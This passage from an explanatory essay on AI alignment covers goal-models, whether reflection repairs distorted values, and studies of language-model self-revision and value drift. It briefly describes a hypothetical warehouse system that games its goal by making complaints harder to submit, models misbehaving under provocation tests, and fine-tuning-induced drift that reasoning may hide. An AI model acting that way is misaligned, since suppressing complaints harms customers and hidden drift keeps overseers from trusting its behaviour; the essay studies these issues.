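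An architect planning a cathedral, for example, may have a rich idea of how its parts should fit together. She can tell whether moving a window would bring the design closer to that idea. But she might have no meaningful answer if asked whether she would prefer a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral or a 60% chance of another.

An agent with a goal-model can often steer without ranking every outcome. A rocket locked onto a target corrects its course whenever it drifts, without calculating whether missing to the left would be worse than missing to the right. Small corrections work best close to the goal. A teenager who wants to run a large company can't rely on them and has to choose between whole plans, such as studying law or starting a business. Ngo suggests that people make such choices partly by maintaining an identity and picking plans that fit it.

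Decision transformers already work somewhat like this. They learn to predict recorded behaviour, such as Atari games. To make one act, a user specifies that the player eventually wins, and the system produces the moves it predicts for such a game. It has no utility function, and it often plays reasonably well. But it can choose moves that accompany winning without causing it, so it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win.

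Goal-models might also help with ontological crises. An agent that knows how the parts of its goal fit together, and why, has more information for revising the goal when one part turns out not to exist. If the architect found that her chosen stone was unavailable, she could still know what it was meant to contribute, which she couldn't learn from just a number attached to "cathedral built of that stone".

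Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate". It also differs less from a utility function once a system has to choose between plans. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, has a picture of the desired result but still scores each predicted state by its distance from that picture. The proposal mainly adds a reason to doubt that a system with a detailed goal must also have a definite ranking of all possible futures.

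### Whether reflection repairs distorted values

Many people hope that a system with somewhat distorted values would improve those values by thinking them over, as people do. Some defenders of slavery, for example, might have changed their minds if they had known more and had time to reflect.

Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, builds on this hope. As Skade explains it, the AI would work out what a person would want if she were smarter and acted on the desires she endorses on reflection. There are many ways to extrapolate this, so the AI would try several and act where they agree. It would then look for agreement among different people's extrapolated values.

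*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that developers already use a process similar to wide reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases, their principles and their background theories until all of them fit together. Developers give a language model written principles, have it criticise and revise its answers, and then test whether it still behaves well when they try to provoke bad behaviour. The paper acknowledges that models sometimes fail these tests, and cites misbehaviour that Anthropic found when it deliberately put models under pressure.

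The opposing view is that reflection makes values consistent without making them better. In the cycle of horse, kayak and parrot, for example, dropping any one of the three preferences removes the inconsistency, but the choice of which to drop determines which item becomes the favourite. The system can't tell from consistency alone which preference was the mistake. Skade likewise warns that different extrapolation procedures may produce different values, and it isn't settled how to reconcile them.

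Suppose the warehouse system wants intact contents, undamaged boxes and few complaints. On reflection, it might decide that all three are ways of serving customers. Or it might decide that the first two mattered only because they prevented complaints, and start making complaints harder to submit. Both principles are simple and account for most of what the system valued before.

Reflection is more likely to correct a value that refers to something the system can learn about. If the system wants what its overseer would endorse, learning more about the overseer can correct its mistakes. If it values undamaged boxes for their own sake, learning that people care about the contents gives it no reason to change. People who came to oppose slavery usually had other concerns, such as sympathy, that new arguments could appeal to. A system with many partly good values would also have such concerns, though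 it could still resolve conflicts between its values in favour of the bad ones.

### Language models that revise themselves

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, Stroganov either gave the model no goal, asked it to make itself happier, or asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose.

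Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained in every model's prompts, even after many revisions. The models differed much more in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all their runs, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs. When Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 versions, GPT-4o was still making changes. About 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt were new, but many edits just replaced one grand adjective with another, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

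This is some evidence against the idea that self-revision soon leads to strange values. But the experiment changed only the models' prompts, so their training kept pulling each new version towards the same assistant. It also measured what the prompts contained, and adding praise of honesty to a prompt doesn't necessarily make the model more honest.

Conversations between copies of a model can drift far from where they started. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes Anthropic's finding that Claude 4 models, when told only to interact with another copy of themselves, tended towards a "spiritual bliss" state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the stages of several models' dialogues, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached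 the spiritual or symbolic stages in the first half and stayed there, but some dialogues never reached them. The finding shows that self-directed conversation can have a stable end point that nobody chose, but not that the models would give up anything to bring about spiritual bliss in the world.

Reasoning before an answer can also change which values a model appears to have. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested versions of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on data with different shares of harmful examples. When 75% of the examples were harmful, the model's answers about self-interest drifted by 21 percentage points if it answered immediately, but by 5 if it first wrote 256 tokens of reasoning. When all the examples were harmful, reasoning reduced the drift from 40 points to 20, and the drift levelled off at about 16 with longer reasoning.

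The paper treats this as reasoning hiding the drift. It could also be called repair, since the model's answers were better after reasoning. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about how the model will behave when it has to act quickly or when it reasons towards a harmful conclusion. Reasoning also raised the share of aligned answers from 84% to 97% in the version with no harmful training data, so part of the apparent recovery came from all the models' scores approaching the maximum.

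### Drift through conversation, reading and memory

A model's answers can also shift as text accumulates in its context, even though its parameters stay the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after an activity. Some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, or faced ten rounds of persuasion. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political topics on the web. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position.

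| Activity | GPT-5, stated positions changed | GPT-5, actions changed | Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed | Claude Sonnet 4, actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The first two rows used different questions from the last two, so comparing them doesn't show that debate has a stronger effect than reading. Stated positions usually changed early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on. A model that changes its mind after a good argument may be reasoning well, and the percentages don't distinguish this from giving in to pressure. Either way, a test at the start of a session can be a poor predictor of what the model will favour later. Systems with persistent memory could carry such changes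 from one session to the next.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models departed from a user's stated goals in long interactions and found that this drift levelled off. For example, drift would level off at five units if each turn added one unit and removed 20% of what had already built up. If reminders of the goal raised the share removed to 40%, it would level off at 2.5 units. Reminders did reduce drift in the experiments.

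A low rate of drift can be misleading if the values were distorted from the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave language models personas based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values, and had them talk to one another repeatedly. By the stricter of its two measures, at most 6.4% of a model's personas drifted. But this measure compared each persona's whole history with its first two conversations, so it missed any change that happened immediately. Across the simulated population, combinations of values that were rare in the survey became more common, and personas that began balanced between survival and self-expression often came out favouring survival.
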